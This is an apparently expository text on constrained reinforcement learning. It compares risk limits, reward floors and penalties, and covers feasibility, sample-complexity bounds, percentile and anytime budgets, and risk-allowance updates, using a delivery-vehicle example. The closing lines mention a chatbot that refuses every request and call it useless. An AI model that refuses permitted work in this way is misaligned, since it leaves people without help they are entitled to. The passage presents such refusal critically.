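With partial observation, the achievable pairs of expected reward and risk remain convex if the agent can remember the result of a random draw, but they may not if it has no memory. Suppose the vehicle passes two junctions that look identical to it. Turning left at both leads to Long, turning right at both leads to Short, and any other combination ends in the ditch. If the vehicle draws once at the start, and turns right at both junctions with probability 0.375 and left at both otherwise, its risk is 0.05. If it draws separately at each junction with the same probabilities, its turns disagree 47% of the time and its risk is about 0.49. A memoryless agent therefore cannot achieve the pairs on the line between Long and Short, so a limit on risk can no longer be exchanged for a floor on reward there.

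Uncertainty about the transition probabilities makes even problem C hard. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) studies policies that must meet their constraints under every model in a given set. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the others. If the model is known, the same question can be answered in polynomial time.

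Learned policies can miss the frontier, as those for Bohez and colleagues' walking robot and Brázdil and colleagues' maze robot did in some tests. Two learners given equivalent versions of A and B may therefore return quite different policies. The equivalence can still be used to check a learner's result. If a learner under a risk limit reaches a reward of 7, one can train a second learner to minimise risk with a reward floor of 7. If the second finds a lower risk, the first could have reduced its risk without losing reward, and perhaps could have earned more reward within its risk limit.

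### What each formulation keeps fixed

A failure limit and a reward floor that select the same policies under one model may not do so under another. Suppose rain doubles the risk of every plan but leaves average rewards unchanged, and the vehicle accounts for this when it replans with the same limit and floor.

| Requirement | Dry: risk, reward | Wet: risk, reward |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limit of 0.05 | 0.05, 7.5 | 0.05, 6.25 |
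| Reward floor of 7.5 | 0.05, 7.5 | 0.10, 7.5 |
| Penalty of 50 | any mixture of Long and Short | 0.04, 6 |
| Limit of 0.05 and floor of 7 | between 0.04 and 0.05, 7 and 7.5 | no policy |

On dry ground, the first two rows are the same policy, and the third allows it. In the rain, the risk limit keeps the danger constant but reduces the reward, while the floor keeps the deliveries constant but doubles the danger. Choosing between A and B means choosing which of these to hold constant, and the dry frontier is not enough to decide. A regulator who wants the same protection in all weather has reason to insist on a limit, while a clinic that needs a certain quantity of medicine has reason to insist on a floor. The clinic should also set a limit, because the floor alone would require the vehicle to go out in any weather.

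With the penalty, the vehicle switches to Long because each additional unit of reward now requires a greater risk of failure. That is correct if a failure is still as bad as losing 50 units of reward, and only this response weighs the rain's effects on both expected reward and failure probability. With both a limit on failure probability and a floor on expected reward, no policy is acceptable and someone has to decide what to do. This is inconvenient, but it may be what the owner wants when conditions have changed this much.

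A reference policy is always feasible only if someone keeps its figures up to date. If the limits are set from Middle's figures for dry weather, a risk of 0.045 and a reward of 7, no policy is feasible in the rain, including Middle. Middle's figures for rain raise the risk limit to 0.09, so an operator who updates the reference would accept twice the risk without having decided to.

The equivalence affects aspiration sets the least, because they accept policies below the frontier. Luo and Pappas prove that anyone who always prefers improving one total while the others stay the same will choose a policy on the frontier. Someone content with Middle when a better mixture is available must therefore reject that premise, either because they value predictability or because they doubt that more measured reward is better.

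## What a reward floor costs in feasibility and data

When a risk limit and a reward floor apply together, they may leave many acceptable policies, one or none. For the vehicle with four plans and a risk limit of 0.05, the outcome depends on the floor:

| Reward floor | Share of Short in acceptable mixtures of Long and Short | Acceptable single plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 37.5% | Stay, Long, Middle |
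| 6 | 0 to 37.5% | Long, Middle |
| 7 | 25% to 37.5% | Middle |
| 7.5 | exactly 37.5% | none |
| 8 | none | none |

With a floor of 7, the acceptable mixtures of Long and Short range from 25% Short (the solution to problem B) to 37.5% Short (the solution to problem A). Some mixtures that include Stay or Middle also qualify. With a floor of 7.5, only one policy qualifies. With a floor of 8, none does, because a policy with that reward has a risk of at least 0.06, which is above the risk limit. A vehicle that may not randomise has no acceptable policy once the floor exceeds 7, because Middle no longer qualifies.

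A reward floor only removes policies, so it never makes an unsafe policy acceptable. A floor of 7.5 or lower leaves the solution to problem A unchanged, because the best policy within the risk limit already has an expected reward of 7.5. A planner that can compute this policy exactly therefore gains little from a floor of 7.

The floor matters more when the learner may miss the best policy, because leaving the vehicle parked then counts as a visible failure to meet the floor. It also matters when the owner wants to optimise something other than reward. If the owner asks for the acceptable policy with the least battery wear, the vehicle stays parked unless the policy must also meet a reward floor.

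### The Slater margin

A feasible problem can still leave very little room for error. The Slater margin, ζ, measures this room. It is the most that any policy can have to spare on its tightest constraint, meaning the one on which that policy has the least to spare. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) uses this definition for problems with several constraints.

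To put reward and risk on similar scales, divide the vehicle's rewards by 10. The margin is then

ζ = max over π of min{(J(π) − r)/10, δ − ρ(π)}.

With a floor of 6, the policy with the largest margin takes Short with probability 0.0625 and Long otherwise. It earns 6.25 at a risk of 0.025, which leaves a margin of 0.025 on each constraint. With a floor of 7, the policy with the largest margin takes Short with probability 0.271. It earns 7.083 at a risk of 0.0417, and the margin falls to 0.0083 on each constraint. For any floor r from 6 to 7.5, the largest margin is (7.5 − r)/60.

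| Reward floor | ζ | 1/ζ², relative to a floor of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.0083 | 9 |
| 7.4 | 0.0017 | 225 |
| 7.5 | 0 | infinite |

The last column matters because the data needed to meet the constraints exactly can grow as 1/ζ². Raising the floor from 6 to 7 cuts the margin ζ to a third, which multiplies the bound on the data by nine. Dividing rewards by a number other than 10 would change both margins by the same proportion, so the factor would still be nine.

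Without a reward floor, the designer knows before collecting any data that the margin is 0.05, because a parked vehicle has no risk. Adding a floor shrinks the margin and rules out staying parked, the policy known to be safe.

### Why a small margin needs more data

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) explains the effect with a choice between two actions. The first earns a reward of H but falls short of a requirement by ζ. The second earns nothing but exceeds the requirement by ζ. The best policy takes each action half of the time, which meets the requirement exactly and earns H/2.

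Now suppose the learner underestimates the second action's contribution to the requirement by 0.01. If ζ is 0.1, the learner computes that it must take this action with probability 0.1/0.19 = 0.526, and it loses 2.6% of H. If ζ is 0.02, the probability rises to 0.02/0.03 = 0.667, and the loss to 16.7% of H. To keep the loss the same, the estimation error has to shrink in proportion to ζ. Statistical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so a third of the margin requires nine times the data.

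An overestimate would be worse, because the learner would break the requirement. Vaswani and colleagues prevent this by solving the problem with a slightly stricter requirement than the real one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a method for training neural networks, similarly limits an upper bound on the cost instead of the cost itself, to allow for approximation errors.

Such buffers use up the margin. If the vehicle has a floor of 7 and its designer plans with a risk limit of 0.04 to be sure of meeting 0.05, only the mixture with exactly 25% Short satisfies both constraints, which leaves no buffer for the floor. Under a risk limit alone, the designer could always add a buffer, though it would lower the reward.

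### Bounds on the data

Vaswani and colleagues assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Their algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair and builds an estimated model from them. It then adjusts a Lagrange multiplier step by step and mixes all the policies it has found. They compare two goals, both of which allow the policy's reward to fall short of the best by up to ε. "Relaxed feasibility" also allows the policy to violate the constraint by up to ε, while "strict feasibility" allows no violation.

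For S states, A actions and discount factor γ, and apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples are:

- **Relaxed:** SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)
- **Strict:** SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

The relaxed bound matches the best possible bound for an unconstrained MDP, so the constraint requires almost no extra data if small violations are tolerated. The strict bound is higher by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². Since no discounted total can exceed 1/(1 − γ) here, (1 − γ)ζ is the margin as a share of the largest possible total. If that share is 1%, the strict bound is 10,000 times the relaxed one. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this growth on the hardest models.

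A tolerance that is small for reward may be large for risk. With ε = 0.01, a relaxed learner with a risk limit of 0.05 may return a policy with a risk of 0.06. With a limit of 0.001, the risk may be 0.011, eleven times what the user allowed. To keep violations within a tenth of the limit, ε must be 0.005 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second, which raises 1/ε² from 40,000 to 100 million. Relaxed feasibility is therefore worthwhile mainly for the reward floor, where earning 6.9 instead of 7 seldom matters much.

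Three later papers find the same split in other settings. Buckley and colleagues allow d constraints, and their bounds grow in proportion to d in the relaxed case and d³ in the strict case. Adding a floor to a risk limit raises d from 1 to 2, which would multiply the strict bound by eight even if the margin stayed the same. Buckley and colleagues suspect that d³ is too pessimistic, because an earlier bound by Bai and colleagues grows only in proportion to d. The 1/ζ² factor remains whether the bound grows with d or d³.

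*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies endless tasks judged by their long-run average reward per step. Let H be a bound on how much the state can affect later totals relative to that average, and B a bound on the expected time before the agent settles into states that it keeps revisiting. The relaxed bound is SA(B + H)/ε², and the strict bound is SA(B + H)/(ε²ζ²). The agent draws one policy from a mixture at the start and follows it forever.

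A simulator can show the learner any situation on request, whereas a real robot has to reach it first. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that learning without a simulator need not change the rates. For runs of H steps with one constraint, their learner needs about SAH³/ε² runs in the relaxed case and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) in the strict case. This fixed-length setting suits a risk limit well because it does not discount costs.

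Their strict guarantee covers only the policy that the learner returns at the end. During learning, individual policies may exceed the limit, and the measure of total violation lets safe runs offset unsafe ones. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but less so for a real vehicle, which could crash during learning.

These are all worst-case rates for models with finitely many states and actions, and most of the analysis assumes that the rewards and costs are known. The rates omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how data requirements grow but can't be used to calculate how many trips a particular vehicle needs. For instance, with ten steps and a margin of 0.05, the strict bound of Liu and colleagues is 40,000 times the relaxed one, but an easy problem may need far fewer runs than either. The theorems don't cover most neural networks.

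The strict algorithms also require ζ, or at least a positive lower bound on it, as an input. Vaswani and colleagues can estimate ζ to within a factor of two with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) additional samples, but Buckley and colleagues consider it hard to estimate in practice. An underestimate still works but requires more data.

One could also avoid the second constraint by solving problem A accurately enough. The best reward within the risk limit is 7.5, so a policy that meets the limit and loses at most 0.5 also meets a floor of 7. For a floor of 6, it may lose 1.5. The higher floor permits only a third of the loss, and the bound grows as 1/ε², so the data requirement is again nine times larger. In this approach the margin stays at 0.05, and the floor affects the data requirement through ε instead.

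### Testing whether any policy exists

The strict bounds above assume that some policy meets the constraints by some margin. A designer who has just added a floor may not know whether such a policy exists. *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues, 2024) notes that methods for constrained learning generally assume feasibility, and studies how to test it first.

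In their setting, the learner makes single decisions, each described by d numbers, and observes noisy scores that depend linearly on those numbers. Their test runs an algorithm that seeks high scores and tracks whether the running average is clearly above or below the requirement. A reward floor can be one of the requirements. The test needs about d²/Γ² samples, where Γ is the margin, which is negative when no decision meets every requirement. In the worst case, any reliable test needs at least about d/Γ² samples.

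For the vehicle, Γ is 0.0083 with a floor of 7 and −0.0083 with a floor of 8. By this measure, the two floors are equally hard to tell from the borderline case of 7.5. When the options are separate and unrelated, however, proving infeasibility can take more data than proving feasibility, because the tester has to rule out every option instead of finding one good one.

Testing feasibility can still take much less data than finding the best policy. Gangrade and colleagues give the example of a company that wants as much work as possible from a pool of workers while keeping quality above a minimum. The best solution may use workers who barely meet the minimum, and it takes a lot of data to confirm that they do. To show that some solution exists, the company only has to find one worker who is clearly good enough.

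### Checking both limits by trial

A developer can check a candidate policy through repeated trials, without a model and however many states the problem has. For the risk limit, the simplest test is a series of runs without failure. A policy with a true risk of 5% or more completes 59 independent runs without failure less than 5% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. So 59 failure-free runs support the claim that the risk is below 5%, at 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% needs 2,995 such runs, and the 0.001% that the passenger to Bedford accepts needs about 300,000.

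Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is sufficient to check the reward floor for any distribution of rewards with a known range. The average of n independent runs exceeds the true mean by at least a fraction t of that range with probability at most e^(−2nt²). With t = 0.05, 600 runs bring this probability below 5%.

Which limit is harder to check therefore depends on how strict the risk limit is. At 5%, the reward check needs about ten times as many runs as the risk check. At 0.1%, the risk check needs about five times as many as the reward check. The same runs can be used for both checks, so the total needed is the larger of the two numbers. To keep the chance of an error in either check below 5%, each check can be allowed a 2.5% chance of error. With a 5% risk limit, the risk check then needs 72 runs instead of 59, and the reward check needs 738 instead of 600.

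A good policy can easily fail these tests. Long has a risk of 0.02, but it completes 59 runs without failure only 30% of the time. Middle, with a risk of 0.045, does so less than 7% of the time. A test that permits some failures needs roughly 250 runs to give Long an 80% chance of passing, and roughly 11,000 to give Middle the same chance. Middle's expected reward is exactly 7, so no number of runs could reliably confirm that it meets a floor of 7.

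The reward check has the same weakness. If a single trip can earn from 0 to 20, a margin of 5% of the range is 1 unit, so after 600 runs an observed average of 8.2 would support a floor of 7, but 7.1 would not. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable rewards possible, so tests that use the observed variation may need fewer runs.

A high floor makes both checks need a lot of data, because the acceptable policies tend to have rewards barely above the floor and risks barely below the limit. With a floor of 6 instead, the owner could choose the policy with a reward of 6.25 and a risk of 0.025, which is much easier to confirm as safe.

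### When both limits cannot be met

With a risk limit of 0.05 and a floor of 8, the vehicle's owner has four options:

- **Lower the floor** to 7.5, the most that any policy can earn within the risk limit.
- **Raise the risk limit** to 0.06, the least risk at which any policy earns 8.
- **Improve the vehicle or the route.** If better tyres cut Short's risk from 0.10 to 0.08, an even mixture of Long and Short would earn 8 at a risk of 0.05.
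- **Decline to act**, and leave the vehicle parked.

The owner should first check whether the limits are really incompatible. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes two causes of infeasibility: a learner that has not found a good enough policy, and badly designed constraints. In the first case, the learner needs more training, and relaxing a limit would be a mistake. With a known finite model, a linear programme can determine whether any policy meets both limits. This is harder to tell with a learner, because the learned weights on the two constraints keep growing if no such policy exists, but they can also grow for a long time when the learner is merely slow.

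Learning algorithms often respond to infeasibility in ways nobody chose deliberately. When *Constrained Policy Optimization* cannot find an update that meets its cost limit, it ignores reward and only reduces the cost. For the vehicle, this would mean moving towards Stay. Bohez and colleagues' method instead uses a multiplier that favours reward while the floor is unmet. Under an impossible floor of 11, the vehicle would presumably take Short on every trip, running the highest risk available without meeting the floor. Belouadah and colleagues' correction helps only if there is a policy within the limits to return to.

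Controllers that act several times a second cannot wait for a person to decide, so engineers commonly soften the constraints instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) adds a slack variable to each constraint on the system's state. This variable is the amount by which the controller may exceed the constraint, and the method penalizes its use, so a solution always exists. Constraints that involve only the controls, such as the maximum force of a motor, stay hard. The paper acknowledges that softening the constraints does not make the system safe.

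The penalties also determine which limit the vehicle breaks. Suppose the penalty is w₁ for each unit of reward below 8 and w₂ for each unit of risk above 0.05. Between Long and Short, each further unit of reward adds 0.02 to the risk. The vehicle therefore meets the floor and breaks the risk limit if w₂ is less than 50 times w₁, but keeps the risk limit and earns a reward of only 7.5 if w₂ is more than 50 times w₁. A designer who weights both violations equally to be neutral is therefore putting the reward floor ahead of the risk limit.

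When there is time to ask, a planner can propose changes and let a person choose. *Resolving Over-Constrained Probabilistic Temporal Problems through Chance Constraint Relaxation* (Yu, Fang and Williams, 2015) describes such a system for planning deep-sea expeditions. In its example, a scientist wants an underwater robot to observe a volcanic eruption expected at around 10:00. It is 8:00, the journey takes at least 45 minutes each way, and collecting samples takes another 30. The mission can last no more than three hours, with at most a 5% risk that the robot misses the eruption or breaks another time limit.

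The planner finds no solution and proposes extending the mission to four hours and ten minutes. The scientist allows four hours. The planner then proposes raising the risk limit to 7.3%, and the scientist refuses. The scientist accepts its final proposal, to shorten the return journey by six minutes, which would let the plan cover eruptions between 8:45 and 10:51, about 95% of the possibilities.

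To find such proposals, the algorithm identifies a set of requirements that cannot all hold and the ways of relaxing them that would remove the conflict. The user assigns a penalty to each relaxation, and the algorithm looks for the combination with the lowest total penalty. If the user rejects that combination, the algorithm adds the rejection as a new requirement and continues searching. A later journal article, *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty*, lists several relaxations in order of preference. These requirements concern time instead of expected reward, but the same method would suit a reward floor of 8.

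Yu and colleagues treat the risk limit as negotiable, because scientists sometimes accept more risk for an urgent task. Researchers who work on problem A generally give up reward instead. For example, Brázdil and colleagues have an agent that cannot meet its risk limit take the lowest risk it can. Methods based on slack protect most of the reward and accept whatever harm remains. Gangrade and colleagues favour the third option, since practitioners can learn from a negative test that they need a better set of options. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm declines to return a new policy and keeps the current one.

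The best choice depends partly on who bears the risk. An owner who risks only a vehicle can reasonably raise the limit to 0.06 for a valuable load. If passengers or people beside the road could be hurt, the owner gets the reward while others bear the risk, so the owner should not be the one to raise the limit.

Whether to lower the floor also depends on how useful a delivery just below it would be. If the load is food, 7.5 units feed nearly as many people as 8, so little is lost by lowering the floor. If the load is parts for a pump that needs all of them, a policy that falls short may achieve nothing, and the vehicle would run a 5% risk for no benefit. In that case, it is better to improve the route or leave the vehicle parked.

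## What averages over whole runs leave out

A floor on expected reward works for food deliveries, because a large delivery on one day makes up for a small one on another. It is a poor fit for pump parts, because an average of 7 may include many trips that deliver too few to be useful. A limit on an average can also obscure when costs arise during a run, and it does not specify what an agent is still allowed to do partway through.

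### Runs that fall short

Suppose the vehicle delivers nothing when it ends in a ditch and all successful trips on a route earn the same. Middle then earns 7.33 on each successful trip, because 0.955 · 7.33 = 7. Long earns 6.12 and Short earns 11.1.

| Policy | Average reward | Risk | Trips that earn at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long 75%, Short 25% | 7 | 0.04 | 22.5% |
| Middle | 7 | 0.045 | 95.5% |
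| Short | 10 | 0.10 | 90% |

The mixture is the safest policy that averages 7, but it earns less than 7 on more than three-quarters of trips. Middle has the same average and slightly more risk, but it earns less than 7 only when it fails. For someone who needs seven units on every trip, Middle is the best of the three. The frontier shows only averages, so this advantage does not appear on it.

A percentile requirement limits the share of runs that fall short. It has the form

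P(R₀ + R₁ + R₂ + … ≥ v) ≥ 1 − α.

With v = 7 and α = 0.05, Middle qualifies, but no mixture of Long and Short does. Because a vehicle in a ditch earns nothing here, this requirement also keeps the risk at or below 0.05. That would not hold if the vehicle could deliver its load and then crash on the way home.

*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives the example of an employee travelling to work. The car takes 33 minutes on average, but 71 minutes in heavy traffic, which happens one day in ten. The train takes about 37 minutes on average and arrives within 40 minutes on 99% of days. A 35-minute limit on the average would rule out always taking the train, and a requirement to arrive within 40 minutes on 95% of days would rule out always taking the car.

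The employee may also need to always arrive within 60 minutes. Waiting for the train does not guarantee this, because the train can be delayed repeatedly. The best policy is to wait through up to three delays in a row, then go home and cycle. This never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37, which is almost as fast as always waiting for the train.

One can also maximise expected reward while limiting the probability of a low total reward. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* explains the need for this by comparing a policy that has a 1% chance of earning 10,000 with one that has a 99% chance of earning 100. Their expected rewards are 100 and 99, so only the first meets a minimum expected reward of 99.5. If at most 5% of runs may earn less than 100, only the second policy qualifies.

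One way to solve such problems is to add the time and the reward collected so far to the state. States where a run ends with too little reward then count as failures, and the requirement becomes an ordinary risk limit in a larger model. RAMCP, the earlier algorithm in RAlph's maze tests, comes from this paper. It keeps an upper bound on the probability of a low total reward. The bound starts at 1 and falls as the search finds runs that earn enough, so RAMCP can report that it cannot guarantee the limit if the search stops too early.

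The paper tests RAMCP on a maze robot that senses nearby walls but not its exact position and attempts tasks that may go well or badly. A run counted as low if its total reward was below 10. Allowing fewer low runs generally reduced the average reward. Randomisation mattered far more here than for the vehicle. Randomised policies averaged 1,167 even though up to 41% of their runs were allowed to be low, while deterministic policies under the same limit averaged 645. In a smaller maze with a limit of 30%, randomised policies averaged 696 and deterministic ones 107.

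Several percentile requirements can apply together. In another example from Randour and colleagues, 80% of journeys must take at most 40 minutes and 50% must cost at most 10 dollars. A taxi is too expensive and the bus is too unreliable, but trying the bus once and then taking a taxi meets both requirements. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) prove in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* that meeting several requirements can require randomisation. In their proof, one run scores 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and the other scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Choosing between them by coin toss gives each objective a score of 1 half of the time, but no single run scores 1 on both. Someone who needs enough reward and no failure in the same run therefore needs to limit the probability of missing either.

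Policies that meet percentile requirements are also harder to compute. A policy that minimizes average journey time can be found in polynomial time and needs no memory. A policy for a percentile requirement may have to track the time already used, so measuring in seconds instead of minutes can make the model sixty times larger. Randour and colleagues show that the running time stays polynomial in the size of the model for most kinds of total when the requirements are few and fixed. For discounted totals, they can give only an approximate answer, because the exact question is tied to a long-standing open problem.

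This gap is most serious for views that require a minimum average reward, including those that take the minimum from a reference policy. It doesn't arise for a single failure probability, since each run either fails or does not. To choose between an average and a percentile, the owner needs to know how the value of a delivery depends on its size and whether later deliveries can make up for a shortfall. The owner can then use records of individual trips to see how often each policy falls short. A percentile still doesn't measure how far the worst runs fall short, so an owner who cares about that would also have to set a minimum for the average reward of those runs.

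### Average costs and exceeded budgets

Costs that build up during a run need more care than a failure that can happen only once. Suppose the budget for each run is 10. One policy costs 80 in one run out of ten and nothing in the rest, averaging 8. Another always costs 9. A limit of 8.5 on the average cost accepts the first policy and rejects the second, although only the first ever exceeds the budget.

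Wachi and colleagues list seven forms of constraint, which reduce to five if one ignores variants:

- The expected total cost stays within a limit.
- The probability of ever entering an unsafe state stays within a limit.
- The expected cost at each step stays within a limit for that step.
- The total cost stays within the budget in every run.
- The cost at each step stays within a limit in every run.

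They advise choosing a constraint based on how much safety the task demands, since constraints that must hold on every run are safer but usually yield less reward. They also show how to turn a budget for the whole run into a limit on each step. If the budget is 10 and the agent has used 7, the next step may use at most 3.

The form of constraint that is easiest to learn may differ from the one the user wants. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted 95% of runs to have no unsafe steps. They compared three ways of rewarding safety during training: a bonus for every safe step, a bonus only for a completely safe run, and a bonus whenever the last six steps were all safe. The table gives the average reward and the share of completely safe runs for each.

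| Task | Each safe step | Whole safe run | Six safe steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 374, 60% | 3, 61% | 380, 87% |
| Ball, circle | 103, 63% | 18, 81% | 143, 84% |
| Ball, reach | 0.93, 66% | −0.66, 76% | 1.48, 80% |
| Car, run | 241, 56% | 71, 87% | 230, 88% |
| Car, circle | 54.9, 75% | 26.9, 96% | 63.7, 82% |
| Car, reach | 1.18, 89% | 0.01, 97% | 1.69, 88% |

The bonus for a whole safe run matches the goal exactly, but it gives a noisy learning signal because a single number covers 200 steps. The six-step bonus usually gave the best combination of reward and safety, but it never reached 95%. Only the whole-run bonus reached that level, in two tasks, and in one of them the car earned almost no reward. A reward floor would have revealed that this policy was much like the parked vehicle.

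### Cantelli's inequality

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that a run's total cost C exceeds a budget d. Counting such runs gives little information when they are rare. With a limit of 2%, a batch of 100 runs may contain only two. Their method, Canary, instead uses the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost, to which every run contributes. Cantelli's inequality states that for any x > 0,

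P(C − μ ≥ x) ≤ σ²/(σ² + x²).

Setting x = d − μ and requiring the right side to be at most δ gives

(1/δ − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)², with μ ≤ d.

For δ = 0.02, the factor 1/δ − 1 is 49, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the budget. With a budget of 150 and a standard deviation of 10, the average may be at most 80. If costs followed a normal distribution, an average of about 129 would be low enough. Cantelli's condition is stricter because it has to work for every distribution with that mean and variance.

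Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with methods that count the runs over budget or limit the average cost of the worst runs. The tasks involved a walking robot with a limited battery, a robot that moves towards targets among hazards, and a small frozen lake with icy tiles. At most 2% of runs were allowed to exceed the budget. Each entry gives the average reward and the share of runs over budget.

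| Task | No limit | Count | Worst runs | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 1,321, 69.4% | 203, 3.0% | 123, 3.8% | 81, 0.2% |
| Hazards | 69.0, 51.2% | 12.1, 6.0% | 6.4, 1.5% | 4.0, 1.1% |
| Frozen lake | 1.00, 30.8% | 0.96, 4.1% | 0.93, 2.0% | 0.67, 1.6% |

Canary was the only method whose average stayed clearly within the limit in all three tasks, but it earned the least reward of the methods in the table. In the battery task, its average was only a tenth of the limit. Choosing the counting method's policy with probability 0.64 and Canary's otherwise would bring the share over budget to 2% and the average reward to about 159, nearly twice Canary's. A user who needs an average reward of at least 100 might therefore wrongly conclude from Canary alone that the task is infeasible.

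In the battery and hazard tasks, none of the 30 trained policies met Cantelli's condition on average late in training. Most or all of them still stayed within the 2% limit, because the condition is much stricter than necessary. Assuming a normal distribution instead would have been dangerous, since it predicts about two million times fewer overruns in the battery task than occurred. Canary's advantage also depends on most runs having some cost, so it would not help much with a vehicle whose only cost comes from driving into the ditch.

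### Budgets that must hold at every moment

Suppose a trip takes 60 litres of fuel before the first fuel stop, where the car takes on 30 litres, and 10 litres after it. The net consumption is 40 litres, but a car with a 50-litre tank would run out before the stop. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) study budgets that no run may exceed at any moment. They show that a policy can meet a limit on an average or a probability and still exceed such a budget by an arbitrarily large amount.

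To stay within a resource limit on every run without giving up too much reward, an agent has to track how much it has used. Suppose a tank holds 15 litres and the first leg of a trip uses 5 or 10, depending on the wind. The second leg uses 10 at high speed and 5 at low speed. A driver who reads the gauge can go fast on the second leg if the first used only 5 litres, while one who ignores it must always go slowly. Randomising doesn't help under such a limit, because for any randomised policy some deterministic policy uses no more of the resource and earns at least as much reward.

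Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no chance events, because the knapsack problem is a special case. With two budgets, it is NP-hard to find any policy that meets both. Under a single budget on nonnegative costs, an agent that can do nothing at no cost always has an acceptable policy, but if every run must also earn a minimum reward, deciding whether one exists is the knapsack problem. McMahan and Zhu track rounded costs, which can give the best reward in polynomial time if the user tolerates a small budget overrun and no single cost is too large.

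A robot can average 0.5 metres per second by alternating between crawling and running, so Bohez and colleagues also tried setting a minimum in each state. This steadied their four-legged robot's speed during training and slightly reduced its power use. A stricter requirement cannot lower the least power possible, so the saving must have come from steadier learning. The swings they report occurred between stages of training, so they are not evidence of uneven speed within a run. The same minimum in every state can also be impossible to meet. A robot cannot earn the reward for balancing a hanging pole until it has swung the pole up, so the minimum has to vary with the state.

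The difference between these limits matters most to people who control risk by limiting an average cost. The right limit depends on how the harm arises. Wear on a motor adds up, for example, while an empty tank stops the car at once. If accident records show that harm begins above some level, the limit should apply to that level rather than the average.

### Updating the risk allowance

A risk limit set at the start has to change as the run unfolds. Brázdil and colleagues show this with the small model in which action a leads to failure half of the time and otherwise returns the agent to the start. The limit is 0.6. If the agent takes a and then faces a further risk r₁, its total risk is 0.5 + 0.5r₁, so r₁ can be at most 0.2. In general,

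new limit = (old limit − risk from the outcomes that did not occur) / probability of the outcome that did.

Here that is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2. The agent may take a once more with probability 0.4 at most.

If the limit returned to 0.6 after every step, the agent could plan to take action a once and then rest, with a 0.5 probability of failure. Each time it survived, it could make the same plan again. Over four rounds, the probability of failure would reach 94%, even though every plan met the limit when the agent made it.

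The allowance can also rise. When the vehicle draws Short from the mixture, whose overall risk is 0.05, the rule raises the allowance to (0.05 − 0.625 · 0.02)/0.375 = 0.10, which is Short's risk. Resetting the allowance to 0.05 after the draw would forbid Short, even though the mixture's overall risk already includes Short's risk.

Calculating the new risk limit after a chance outcome requires the risk that the agent would actually have taken after the other outcomes. RAlph's experiments used the lowest risk attainable there instead, which is optimistic. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the agent is equally likely to end up in either of two places, each with a harmless option. Wherever it arrives, it assumes no risk in the other place and allows itself a risk of 0.05/0.5 = 0.10. If it does this in both places, the total risk is 0.10, twice the limit. RAMCP avoids this error by taking each new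 limit from the plan it has just computed. The error did not appear in RAlph's tests, but it might in other models.

A limit for a whole run is a promise made before the start, so risks the agent has already survived still restrict what it may do next. One can object that those risks are over, and that two agents in the same state should not face different limits only because one took a more dangerous route there. But someone who wants a fresh allowance at each stage should set a limit for each stage. The length of a run is also a choice. If each day's trip counts as a new run with a failure limit of 0.05, the probability of at least one failure can exceed one half within 14 trips.

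A fixed penalty for failure avoids the problem if reward and failure are discounted at the same rate. The best action then depends only on the current state, because past rewards and risks add the same amount to every option.

### Chasing the floor after bad luck

A reward floor needs the same care. Suppose the vehicle must earn an expected total of 14 over two trips, and the first trip earns 4 or 10 with equal probability. The agent can meet the floor by aiming for an average of 7 on the second trip, whatever the first one earned. The lowest risk at which it can average 7 on that trip is 0.04.

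Suppose instead that the agent must still have an expected total of 14 after seeing the first result. After earning 10 it needs only 4 more, at a risk of 0.013. After earning 4 it needs 10 more, so it must take Short, at a risk of 0.10. The average risk of the second trip rises from 0.04 to 0.057, with no gain in average reward. Each further unit of reward adds at least as much risk as the one before, so requiring more after a poor first trip raises the risk by more than requiring less after a good one lowers it. If the first trip had earned 3, no policy could reach an expected total of 14.

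The gamble is correct if the owner needs 14 units in each run. RAMCP updates its threshold in this way, replacing v with (v − R)/γ after it receives a reward R, because its requirement applies to the total of each run. Applying this update to a floor that was meant as an average is an error. Dima and colleagues' aspiration sets avoid this error by setting a target for each outcome so that together the targets preserve the original average.

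Changing limits therefore cause the most trouble for agents that replan during a run under a risk limit or a reward floor. Simulating complete runs with the agent's actual update rule is a better test than checking each plan separately, since every plan may meet the limit that applies when it is made. The failures can then be counted, with a separate look at the runs that began badly. If failures are concentrated in those runs, the agent may be taking extra risks to reach its reward floor.

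## Helpfulness and harm limits in training language models

A chatbot that refuses every request does no harm but is as useless as the parked vehicle. Some researchers who train language models, the programs behind chatbots, therefore treat helpfulness as the reward and look for the most helpful model that keeps harm within a limit.

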